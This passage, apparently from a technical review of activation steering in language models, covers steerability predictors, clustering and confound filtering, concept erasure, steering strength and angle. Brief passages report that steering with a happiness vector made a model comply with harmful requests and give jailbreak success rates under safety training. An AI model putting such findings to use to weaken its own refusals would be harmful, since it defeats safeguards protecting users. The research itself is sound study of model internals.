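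They call SNR the best predictor, but SNR and agreement performed almost equally well. SNR had the higher ordinary correlation on five of the six models, while agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation on all six. In their artificial activations, agreement tracked the accuracy of the estimated direction about as well as SNR did. These results don't show whether consistency or a large share of the variance matters more.

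Intrinsic dimension predicted steerability much less well. It estimates how many dimensions the difference vectors vary in, so a high value might suggest that a concept is too complex for one vector. Its rank correlation with steerability was between −0.08 and 0.29, and was mostly positive for the truthfulness and safety datasets but mostly negative for personality and opinions. The number of dimensions therefore seems to matter less than whether the difference vectors share a large component.

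Agreement predicted steerability well for all three kinds of dataset, but least well for personality and opinions. The rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 for truthfulness, 0.73 to 0.82 for safety, and 0.57 to 0.78 for personality and opinions.

### Why the study of 50 behaviours found no link

Chance is unlikely to explain why Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between separation and steering success (r = −0.045). With 50 behaviours, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, well below the correlations that Bhattarai and Alhanai found. But the two studies differ in almost every other respect:

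| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Personality and opinions, truthfulness, safety | Personality traits, misalignment, character types, public figures, writing style |
| Output | Choice between two answers | Whole text, graded by GPT-4.1 |
| Success | Change in preference per unit of strength | Average expression of the behaviour |
| Separation | Relative to the spread | Not divided by the spread |
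| Models | Six, at many layers | Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 15 |

Different measures of separation may explain much of the disagreement. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested the squared distance between the group means without dividing it by the spread. On the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with their personality and opinion datasets, this distance had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, almost the same as Bas and Novak's result. Dividing by the spread raised the correlation to 0.70.

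This comparison isn't exact, because Bhattarai and Alhanai combined many layers and Bas and Novak used only one. Distances between activations can differ greatly from layer to layer, which could hide a link within each layer. The rank correlation for the undivided distance was 0.49, so the order of the distances contained some information. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the undivided distance had an ordinary correlation with steerability of 0.60 to 0.72.

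The range of behaviours probably matters too. For personality traits, Bas and Novak's steered answers averaged 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 when they prompted the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the facts and vocabulary that an impersonation needs. Texts written as Marie Curie may still differ greatly from ordinary ones in topic and wording, so the separation would be large even though steering works poorly. Mixing impersonations with personality traits could therefore hide a link between separation and steering success that holds within each group.

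Vector length also affects the measures of success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai's slope tends to rise with length. In Bas and Novak's free text, as steering strength increased, expression of the behaviour rose and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A long vector could therefore produce a steep slope in one study and exceed the strength at which expression peaks in the other. Calculating agreement and d′ for the 50 behaviours, and scaling every added vector to the same length, would distinguish between these explanations.

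### One concept in several clusters

Agreement can be low because a concept takes several distinct forms. Toxic writing, for example, includes insults, threats and slurs. If each form has its own cluster of activations, the average difference may not be the right shift for any one cluster.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, called CHaRS. It divides the activations without the concept into K clusters with centres aᵢ, and those with the concept into K clusters with centres bⱼ. It then matches the two sets using optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another, which here minimises the total squared distance between matched centres.

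Suppose the clusters without the concept are centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0), and those with it on (2, 6) and (12, −6). Matching them in the order listed gives a total squared distance of 40 + 40 = 80. The opposite matching gives 180 + 100 = 280, so optimal transport uses the first. The two clusters then shift by (2, 6) and (2, −6), whereas difference of means would shift both by (2, 0).

In practice, the matching is soft, so a cluster can be partly matched with several others. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between aᵢ and bⱼ, the steered activation is:

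h′ = h + α Σ wᵢⱼ(h) (bⱼ − aᵢ)

wᵢⱼ(h) ∝ Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to one, and σ sets how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. An activation near (0, 0) therefore moves mostly by (2, 6), and one near (10, 0) moves mostly by (2, −6). With only one cluster on each side, the method reduces to difference of means.

In tests, CHaRS reduced toxic output more than earlier methods did, without worsening perplexity or performance on other tasks. *IDEEA* (2026) also chooses the shift by matching activations to clusters.

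This is good evidence that making the shift depend on the input can help, but weaker evidence that concepts form separate clusters. The clustering algorithm, k-means, returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even from a single continuous cloud of points. Dividing such a cloud into regions could still help if the right shift changed gradually across it.

The method also works only if the starting activation predicts which shift is appropriate. In case B, the two starting points are only 1 unit apart but need very different shifts, so the method would give them nearly the same one. More clusters also leave fewer examples for each centre. Splitting 200 texts evenly into five clusters leaves 40 per cluster, which makes the sampling error in each centre about 2.2 (√5) times as large for the same spread. Clustering therefore helps only if the shifts differ by more than this added error.

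### Steering towards the more probable answer

Reversed effects may also have causes that clustering doesn't address. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) traces them to the 1 to 5 percent of the vector's squared length that lies along directions to which the output is erratically sensitive. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) argues instead that the vector often represents something other than the intended concept.

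They define an answer basin as the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, such as every worked solution that ends in 42. The basin's mass is the total probability of those continuations. They hypothesize that the activation at the end of an answer represents how probable that answer is compared with the alternatives. Correct answers are often more probable, so the average difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers would largely represent high probability. Adding that difference would then strengthen whichever answer was already more probable.

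A calculation with two possible answers shows why this would cause reversals. Suppose one vector doubles the odds of the correct answer. A second vector raises the odds to the power 1.5, which favours whichever answer is ahead:

| Correct answer's initial probability | Odds doubled | Odds raised to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 89% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

The two vectors have the same effect on the first question and opposite effects on the second. A test set made up mostly of questions like the first would hardly distinguish them.

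Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-3-4B, using questions about social bias and safety. They computed one vector for each dataset by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers, and kept it fixed. On both datasets, steering raised the log-probability of the initially more probable answer more than that of the other answer, whether the initially more probable one was correct or wrong.

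The examples used to build a vector also mattered. Yu and colleagues computed some vectors from questions where the correct answer was more probable and others from questions where the wrong answer was. They subtracted wrong from correct in both cases, but the two kinds of vector pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection. In a separate test, they trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers to identify the more probable one. On new school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still ranked the correct answer first 78 percent of the time.

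The hypothesis could also explain why directional agreement predicts steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, pairs with a larger gap in probability had longer and more consistent difference vectors, so the model may already strongly prefer one kind of answer in datasets with high agreement. The hypothesis would also help explain why Tan and colleagues' vectors carried over best between prompts where the unsteered model behaved similarly.

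But the vector may instead represent "correct according to the model", a concept slightly different from the one in the labels. When a model gives a wrong answer more probability, it may represent that answer as correct, and such a vector would then strengthen it too. To test this, a researcher could instruct a model to answer falsely, so that the most probable answer is one it represents as false. The result would favour the answer-basin account if the vector strengthened that answer, and the other explanation if the vector weakened it.

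The steering tests also cover only one model and questions with fixed answers. In open-ended writing, it is much harder to decide which continuations count as the same answer. The multiple-choice datasets of Tan and colleagues allow a simpler check, because their measurements at zero strength already show which answer the unsteered model prefers. If the hypothesis explains their reversals, the inputs that steering moved the wrong way should mostly be those where the unsteered model preferred the other answer.

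## When a concept is mixed with other content

Many concept vectors also represent other content, so steering with them changes more than the target concept. For example, a vector meant to represent correctness may also represent how probable an answer is. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite two cases from earlier research. Steering with a vector for happiness made a model comply with harmful requests, and strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias made a model more biased about age.

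### How far a push moves other concepts

Let θ be the angle between the concept vector and the direction of a second concept. A push of length s along the concept vector changes the score of the second concept by:

side effect = s × cos θ

The side effect is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. In the toy model with four texts, the concept vector was (3, 4). Suppose formality lies along the first dimension, (1, 0), so its cosine with the concept vector is 0.6. Adding half the concept vector, a push of length 2.5, raises the formality score by 1.5.

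Entanglement is this overlap between one concept's direction and the directions that carry other content. How much it matters depends on the size of the push relative to the typical distance between formal and informal texts. The push in the example is enough to turn an informal text into a formal one if that distance is 1.5 units, but too small to notice if it is 30.

A researcher who knows the second direction can subtract the overlapping part from the concept vector. Steering then no longer moves the second concept, but it moves the target only 1 − cos²θ times as far. That is 64 percent as far if the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, and 19 percent if it is 0.9. Restoring the full effect in the second case requires a vector 2.3 times as long as the original, with more risk of damaging something else.

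A steering vector can overlap with other content because the example texts also differ in something else, such as length. Choosing better-matched texts removes this overlap. But the model may also represent cheerfulness partly along the direction it uses for holidays, in which case even a perfectly balanced sample would give an overlapping vector.

### Filtering out confounds

Researchers rarely know every confound in their texts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes Contrastive Covariance Steering, which looks for confounds by comparing the target concept with many others. The method needs a set of texts for each concept, but no labels for topic, style or length.

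The method averages the activations for each concept, then averages those means to get a grand mean. It subtracts the grand mean from the target concept's mean to get a displacement δ, which replaces the usual difference in activations between texts with and without the concept.

It then measures how far each concept's activations extend from the grand mean in every direction. A matrix S records this for each concept. Along any single direction, S gives the average squared coordinate of the activations, measured from the grand mean. The method combines these matrices into one:

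A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

The number r sets how strongly the method penalises directions along which the other concepts also vary. Take r = 1 and two directions:

| Direction | Target | Average of other concepts | Value in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Tone | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The target's activations vary most by topic, so a principal component analysis would put topic first. The contrastive method puts tone first, because the other concepts hardly vary along it. It keeps the k directions with the highest values, found with a single eigendecomposition, and discards the rest of the displacement. What remains is the steering vector:

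v = P δ

Here P is the projection onto the k directions.

Xenos and colleagues tested whether this removes confounds by deliberately introducing one. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 percent of its examples from a single group. With the skewed set, the unfiltered displacement had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which was 88 percent of its score with the natural mix. Subtracting the known topic direction by hand gave 0.583, so the filter achieved most of that improvement without any information about the confound.

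The planted topic was a favourable case because topic also varies within the other concepts. If only the target's texts were unusually long, length would be a direction along which only the target stands out, and the method would keep it.

Xenos and colleagues also compared the method with six other ways of steering, on three models with eight or nine billion parameters and in four domains. These were AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were:

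| Domain (maximum score) | Unsteered | Prompting | Difference of means | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality (100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| TruthfulQA (100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

Contrastive covariance scored higher than the other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and domain, although for personality on Llama-3.1-8B its lead was only 83.1 to 82.9. Prompting scored higher than contrastive covariance on AxBench for every model, but lower everywhere else. When 23 people rated 296 of the AxBench answers, they ranked the methods in the same order as the language model judge. They found more of the concept in the answers produced with contrastive covariance, but rated those answers somewhat lower on fluency and relevance.

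Part of the method's advantage comes from tuning, because the researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, while difference of means has no such settings. With k and r fixed throughout, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench score on Gemma dropped to 0.70.

Removing confounds may not be the only reason the projection works. The fixed choice keeps 32 directions out of several thousand, which probably also discards much of the sampling error that makes a concept hard to locate when it accounts for little of the variance. Projecting an ordinary difference-of-means vector in the same way raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36, and either effect could explain that gain.

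Hiramatsu and colleagues split the steering vector into parts instead. They match each activation from texts with the concept to the most similar one from texts without it, subtract one from the other, and train a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference as a sum of a few basis vectors. To find out what a basis vector represents, they steer with it and have a language model describe how the answers changed. In a vector for unsafe content, they found components related to refusal, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The result doesn't show why refusal was mixed in. The example texts may have differed in how much they called for refusal, or the model may represent danger and refusal along overlapping directions.

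### What can be erased without damage

Better texts can't separate a concept from other content when the two overlap in the model itself. Researchers often study this overlap by trying to erase the concept, which means changing the activations so that it can no longer be detected in them, and then checking what other information was lost.

*LEACE* (2023) solves the linear version of this problem exactly. It replaces each activation x with:

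r(x) = Px + b

The matrix P removes part of the activation and b restores the average. Let z be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. A linear probe can learn nothing about z from the edited activations exactly when:

P × Cov(x, z) = 0

This covariance points along the difference of means, so P has to remove only one direction. In the toy model, removing the component along (3, 4) leaves one text at 1.0 and one at −1.8 in each group. The two groups are now identical, but the texts within each group still differ. LEACE finds the edit that changes the activations least among those that meet the condition. Even this edit can do harm, because it also removes any other content along that direction.

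A concept can also be present in a form that no linear probe detects. Suppose four activations are equally common:

| Concept | Activations |
|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| Absent | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so there is no difference of means to add or remove, and a trained linear probe would give every text a probability of one half. Checking whether the two numbers have the same sign still identifies the concept every time.

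Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (later retitled *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*) that erasure without damage is impossible in the general nonlinear case. Their theorem states that any edit that makes the activations fully independent of the concept distorts them more than replacing them all with their average would, unless the edit is itself constant. Replacing them all with their average destroys all information, so no useful edit could erase the concept completely.

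The theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that if the edited activation is independent of the concept, it must be constant once the concept is known, which doesn't follow. The four activations above are a counterexample. Setting the second number to zero leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally common in both groups, so the edited activation is independent of the concept. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every activation with (0, 0).

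Whether this edit removes other content depends on what the numbers represent. Suppose the first represents topic. If the second only helps encode the concept, the edit loses nothing else. But if the second represents tone, topic and tone together determine the concept, so any edit that preserves both also leaves the concept recoverable. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) similarly warns that erasing a nonlinear concept with a linear projection may require removing dimensions that also hold other content.

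Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, study the favourable case in which each activation combines the concept with other content that is statistically independent of it, and both can be recovered from the activation. They train an encoder to turn the activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from this code and the concept's label. They prove that if the encoder and decoder both succeed perfectly, the code keeps all the other content. Giving the decoder a different label then steers the activation.

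Simai and colleagues note that if the other content is related to the concept, no method can erase the concept and preserve all of that content. In their simulations, slight dependence between the two caused only small losses. Their theorem describes the ideal result of training and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. *LEACE* conjectured that editing activations so that no nonlinear probe can detect the concept, without other damage, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

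Harmfulness is unlikely to meet the independence assumption. Requests about explosives are harmful more often than requests about gardening, so a request's topic partly predicts whether it is harmful. The practical warning from Yang, Chen and colleagues may therefore be right for safety, even though their theorem doesn't establish it. In their experiments, a method called Affine Concept Editing cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B to 9 percent, but the model's average score on mathematics and coding was 7 percent, compared with about 44 percent under most of the other methods.

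### Training the model to state the concept

If a concept is hard to separate from other content in a model's current activations, one option is to change the activations through training. Yang, Chen and colleagues propose concept concentration, which rewrites the training answers. Each new answer starts with reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved, a check for unsafe ones, and a decision on whether to refuse, followed by the reply. They expected that a model trained to name the harmful concept first would represent harmfulness along a single direction, which linear methods can act on.

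The supporting derivation adds two simple predictors to the model, one for the concept and one for the reply. When training converges, the covariance between the activations and the concept points along the concept predictor's weights. The derivation uses a first-order approximation and assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. It also doesn't match the trained models, which had no such predictors. Even if the derivation held exactly, it would cover only the linear part of the concept.

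The training set had 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 harmless ones. With LoFiT, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns vectors to add to the outputs of its attention heads, the average success rates over six kinds of jailbreak were:

| Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| With another form of safety reasoning | 17.1% | 18.6% |
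| With concept concentration | 10.4% | 16.9% |

Llama's scores on mathematics and coding did not fall, averaging 44.3 percent with concept concentration and 43.6 percent with ordinary answers. Qwen also refused fewer harmless requests.

The method clearly improves safety, but the table supports a simpler explanation for most of the improvement. Another kind of written reasoning achieved much of the same gain, so the model may refuse more reliably because it has just written that the request is dangerous. The evidence for a change in geometry is a two-dimensional plot in which harmful and harmless requests lie further apart after training. One could test the geometric explanation more directly by measuring how much a linear erasure damages the model before and after training.

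### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Erasure theory concerns whole collections of texts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask what overlap means for a single input, and why the same steering vector works on one prompt and fails on another.

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts as directions, some of those directions must overlap. The overlap need not be large, because when d is in the thousands, the space can hold far more than d nearly perpendicular directions.

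For one prompt, take the activation the model has now and the activation it would have if it expressed the concept fluently. The line from the first to the second is the central axis. Gao and colleagues assume that the difference between the two is a sum of contributions from several concepts, which needn't lie along the axis themselves. For example:

(4, 0) = (3, 2) + (1, −2)

The first term is the target's contribution and the second is another concept's. Their sideways parts, +2 and −2, cancel.

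A vector averaged over many texts will rarely match this prompt's axis exactly. Suppose it is (4, 1) or (4, −1). Both are 14 degrees off the axis, but they contain different mixtures:

| Steering vector | Amount of target | Amount of other concept |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| (4, −1) | 0.875 | 1.375 |

So two vectors can be equally well aligned with the axis while one favours the target and the other favours its competitor.

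A vector with thousands of dimensions can deviate from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues keep two, the part of the target perpendicular to the axis and the main perpendicular direction of all the other concepts. These two directions span the normal plane. Sensitive sectors are the regions of this plane where a deviation contains more of the target than of everything else combined. The hypothesis is named after the axis and the plane around it.

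Knowing the axis isn't enough to find the sensitive sector. The difference (4, 0) could equally be the sum of a target contribution of (3, −2) and another contribution of (1, 2), in which case (4, −1) would be the better vector. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, many mixtures add up to the same difference. Gao and colleagues prove that the size of the deviation can be predicted from the axis and the steering vector, but that its effect can't be predicted reliably. Larger deviations should therefore have regular average effects over many inputs, but the result for any one input stays uncertain.

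They tested this with 100 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, at two layers of each. In the first test, they shrank the part of each steering vector that was perpendicular to the prompt's own axis. When they left more of this part in, the concept appeared and the text broke down at lower steering strengths. Removing it gave the most stable text. This matches the prediction, but shrinking the perpendicular part also shortens the whole steering vector, which would by itself raise the strength needed for both effects. Replacing that part with a random one of equal length would distinguish the two explanations.

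In the second test, the researchers fitted steerability to a formula based on the angle between the steering vector and the axis. As the hypothesis predicts, the correlation rose to a single peak when they varied the formula's exponents. But since they chose the best-fitting exponent at each step, many other smooth relationships could have produced a similar peak.

The third test compared pairs of prompts. If the axis determined the sensitive sector, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This is the most useful of the three results for anyone who steers a model, because it means that two prompts can need nearly the same change and still respond quite differently to the same vector. It doesn't show that overlapping concepts are the cause, since other differences between prompts could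 also weaken the correlation.

The hypothesis fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that a steering vector with a positive average effect can have the opposite effect on some prompts.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a failure that entanglement may explain. Liu used steering to try to correct a model's mistakes on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Steering does work on some clinical concepts, but the target here was whether the model's reasoning would go wrong.

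Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu sorted the 34,532 wrong answers by type:

| Type of failure | Description | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | The model usually answers the question correctly, but not this time | 31.0% |
| Knowledge deficit | The reasoning states false medical facts | 21.5% |
| Broken reasoning | The facts are mostly right but the logic fails | 34.5% |
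| Unclear | | 13.0% |

A wrong answer is labeled overthinking if it is longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers are correct. Over 99 percent of all wrong answers were that long, so the label picks out occasional errors on questions the model can answer, whether or not thinking too long caused them.

Liu trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each finished answer. At the best layer, a probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71.6 percent for separating overthinking errors from other kinds of error, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the larger group. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, accuracy was 54.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The signal therefore arises mostly while the model is answering.

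Liu computed the steering vectors by subtracting the average activation of failed answers from that of correct ones. Liu also tried probe weights, several layers at once, vectors taken from the end of the question, and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Vectors specific to each type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.8 to 2.4). A vector for the direction shared by all types lowered it by 12.1 points. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and 0.8 points.

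The interventions did affect the model, changing between 38 and 56 percent of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. With the shared vector and the overthinking vector, steering made two to almost four correct answers wrong for each error it fixed, and the answers shifted towards one option. The same code also steered refusal successfully, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

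Liu's explanation is that the failure signal shares its direction with the computation that produces correct answers. One piece of evidence is the specificity ratio, which is different from specificity in the sense of leaving other properties unchanged. Liu averaged the vectors for the three types of failure to get a shared direction, then measured how much of each vector lies outside it:

specificity ratio = (squared length perpendicular to the shared direction) / (total squared length)

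For overthinking the ratio was 0.119, so about 88 percent of the vector's squared length lay along the shared direction. Some overlap is inevitable because all three vectors run from wrong answers to correct ones. To avoid this, Liu compared overthinking errors directly with knowledge errors. The difference between the two kinds of error still had a cosine of 0.86 with the direction separating correct from incorrect answers.

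Liu contrasts the low ratio with a value of 0.999 for refusal, which steering does control, and suggests checking the ratio before steering. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the shared direction came from medical failures, and almost any unrelated direction in 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular to it. A random vector would also have a ratio of about 0.999, but it wouldn't steer the model well.

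Erasure gives more direct evidence. When Liu removed the overthinking direction from the activations at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 131 wrong answers becoming right and 177 right answers becoming wrong. Removing each of ten random directions separately raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. So the model's answers depend on something along the overthinking direction, although random directions are a weak control. Liu also set the component along that direction to zero instead of to its average, which *LEACE* would have preserved, so part of the loss could come from moving activations outside their usual range. A variant that adjusted for the spread within each group lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, a drop that chance could explain.

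Across individual questions, the strength of the failure signal, as measured by the probe's confidence, had almost no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002). The probe's confidence therefore does not predict which answers this kind of steering will fix. This is only weak evidence for entanglement, because a vector that did nothing useful for any question would give the same correlation.

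The probe was still useful for choosing which questions to answer. When the model answered only the 60 percent of test questions on which the probe was most confident, the model's accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 percent.

Liu acknowledges that the direction may be a necessary part of correct reasoning rather than an error signal mixed with it. Erasing it would lower accuracy in either case. Steering may also have failed for a reason other than entanglement, because a fixed vector applies the same shift to every question, while the errors involve different diseases, drugs and inferences. A small nonlinear network, whose correction depends on the activation it receives, did somewhat better after training on the same correct and failed answers. It fixed 140 answers and damaged 104, a net gain of 2.8 points.

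## How hard and where to push

A vector that represents the right concept can still fail if the researcher adds it too weakly, too strongly, at the wrong layer or at the wrong tokens. Liu tried 29 configurations on medical questions before concluding that fixed steering did not help. Many studies try far fewer, so these choices may explain some of the difference between concepts that respond to steering and concepts that don't.

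### Too little, enough and too much

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how steering strength affects a model's answers for 150 concepts. They steered three models, each with about two to three billion parameters, on 50 prompts, using 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe vectors. A language model then sorted the 1.4 million answers into three groups. An answer is understeered if the concept is missing, successful if it shows the concept and answers the prompt coherently, and oversteered if it no longer answers the prompt coherently. If the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is emoji use, a plain definition is understeered, a definition with an emoji is successful, and a long row of emojis is oversteered.

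As the steering strength α increases, understeering becomes steadily less common and oversteering steadily more common, so success rises and then falls. The position and width of the range of α that works differ greatly between concepts. Some concepts go from understeered to oversteered within a small range of α, while others respond gradually. The prompt also shifts this range, but less than the concept does.

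With difference-of-means vectors, the percentages of successful answers were:

| Model | Surface features | Organisation of the answer | Persona, style and topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 21 | 20 |

These rates look poor partly because they cover every strength tested. If steering worked perfectly for each concept but only within one fifth of the range, and the successful ranges were spread evenly, steering at any single strength would succeed for only 20 percent of concepts, even though all of them were steerable.

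Surface features, such as emojis, capital letters and punctuation, did worst on every model. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture them less well than they capture more abstract concepts. The emoji example suggests another possible reason, which is that a constant push at every generated token makes emojis more likely everywhere, but a good answer needs only a few. Steering can still work on surface features, since Galeone and colleagues completely controlled code-block marks with a vector built from the output weights.

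### Why success falls again

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains these curves with a simplified language model. In this model, a concept is a set of words, each context belongs to one concept, and the model has learned the exact probability of every next word. The logits are a linear function of the activation, so no later layers transform the steered activation.

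For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. Adding α times the difference-of-means vector raises the word's logit by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all words. If p₀ is the original probability, the steered probability is:

p_α(z) = p₀(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) exp(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Differentiating gives the rate at which a word gains or loses probability:

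dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each word's M by the word's current probability, so it rises as probability moves to words with high M. A word gains probability only while its M is above this average. The paper's main theorem follows from this. For every word between the extremes of M, probability rises to a single peak and then falls, and words outside the target concept peak before words inside it. Only the words with the highest M keep gaining probability.

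Suppose the concept is joy and the vocabulary has two joyful words:

| α | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | All other words (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 4 | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| 6 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The combined probability of the joyful words rises throughout, following the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts for the target concept. At α = 2, the model still gives other words enough probability to form a sentence, but at α = 6 it can do little except repeat "ecstatic". A judge who requires both the concept and a coherent answer would see the success rate rise and then fall as α increases.

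The theory also describes how steering affects the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. For small α:

increase in loss ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M)

The added loss has no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. The probability of the concept changes in proportion to α at first, so a weak push makes the concept more likely while adding little loss. In the example, doubling α from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the gain in joyful words from 1.9 to 4.4 percentage points and the added loss from 0.003 to 0.013.

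Among other differences from this model, real transformers rescale the activation before computing the logits, so a very long steering vector outweighs everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. On eleven models, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large α, as predicted. The share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most probable next token and the text degenerated. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the added loss within a fixed limit.

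The concept score alone can be misleading, because a push that raises it can also make the model's answers worse. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed Qwen3.5-2B from English towards Chinese while it answered 200 school science questions. With a moderate push, 98 percent of answers contained Chinese reasoning, and accuracy fell from 92 percent unsteered to 80.5 percent, mostly because some answers were in an invalid format. With a strong push, every answer contained Chinese, but none gave a valid final answer.

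The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering made text from Qwen3.6-27B less coherent at higher strengths.

### Angle and length

The same α can be a strong push for one activation and a weak one for another. Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length, and the size of each change depends on the activation's original length. Take a push of length 10 and two activations perpendicular to it:

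| | Short activation | Long activation |
|---|---|---|
| Length before | 10 | 40 |
| Length after | 14.1 | 41.2 |
| Angle to the concept vector before | 90° | 90° |
| Angle after | 45° | 76° |

The short activation turns by 45 degrees and grows by 41 percent, while the long one turns by 14 degrees and grows by 3 percent. The remedy is again to scale the push to each activation's length, which Xenos and colleagues do because lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families. A push of 25 percent of each activation's length would turn both by 14 degrees.

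The final angle also depends on the starting angle, even when the push is scaled to the activation's length. If an activation of length 10 starts 60 degrees from the concept vector, a push of length 10 along that vector turns it by 30 degrees and makes it 73 percent longer. If it starts at 120 degrees, the same push turns it by 60 degrees and leaves its length unchanged.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied changes in angle and length separately on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on ordinary activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on length alone. Removing the length hardly affected accuracy, and probes trained on length alone did little better than chance. The information about these three concepts is therefore almost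 entirely in the angle.

They then steered with separate controls for angle and length:

h′ = β‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here s is the concept vector and u is the part of h perpendicular to s, both scaled to length one. The number γ sets the cosine of the angle between the new activation and the concept vector, and β multiplies the activation's original length. Setting γ = 0.7 puts every activation at about 46 degrees from the concept vector, whatever its starting angle.

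At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Some earlier methods rotate the activation and keep its length fixed to protect fluency, but this constraint made the text worse when the push was strong.

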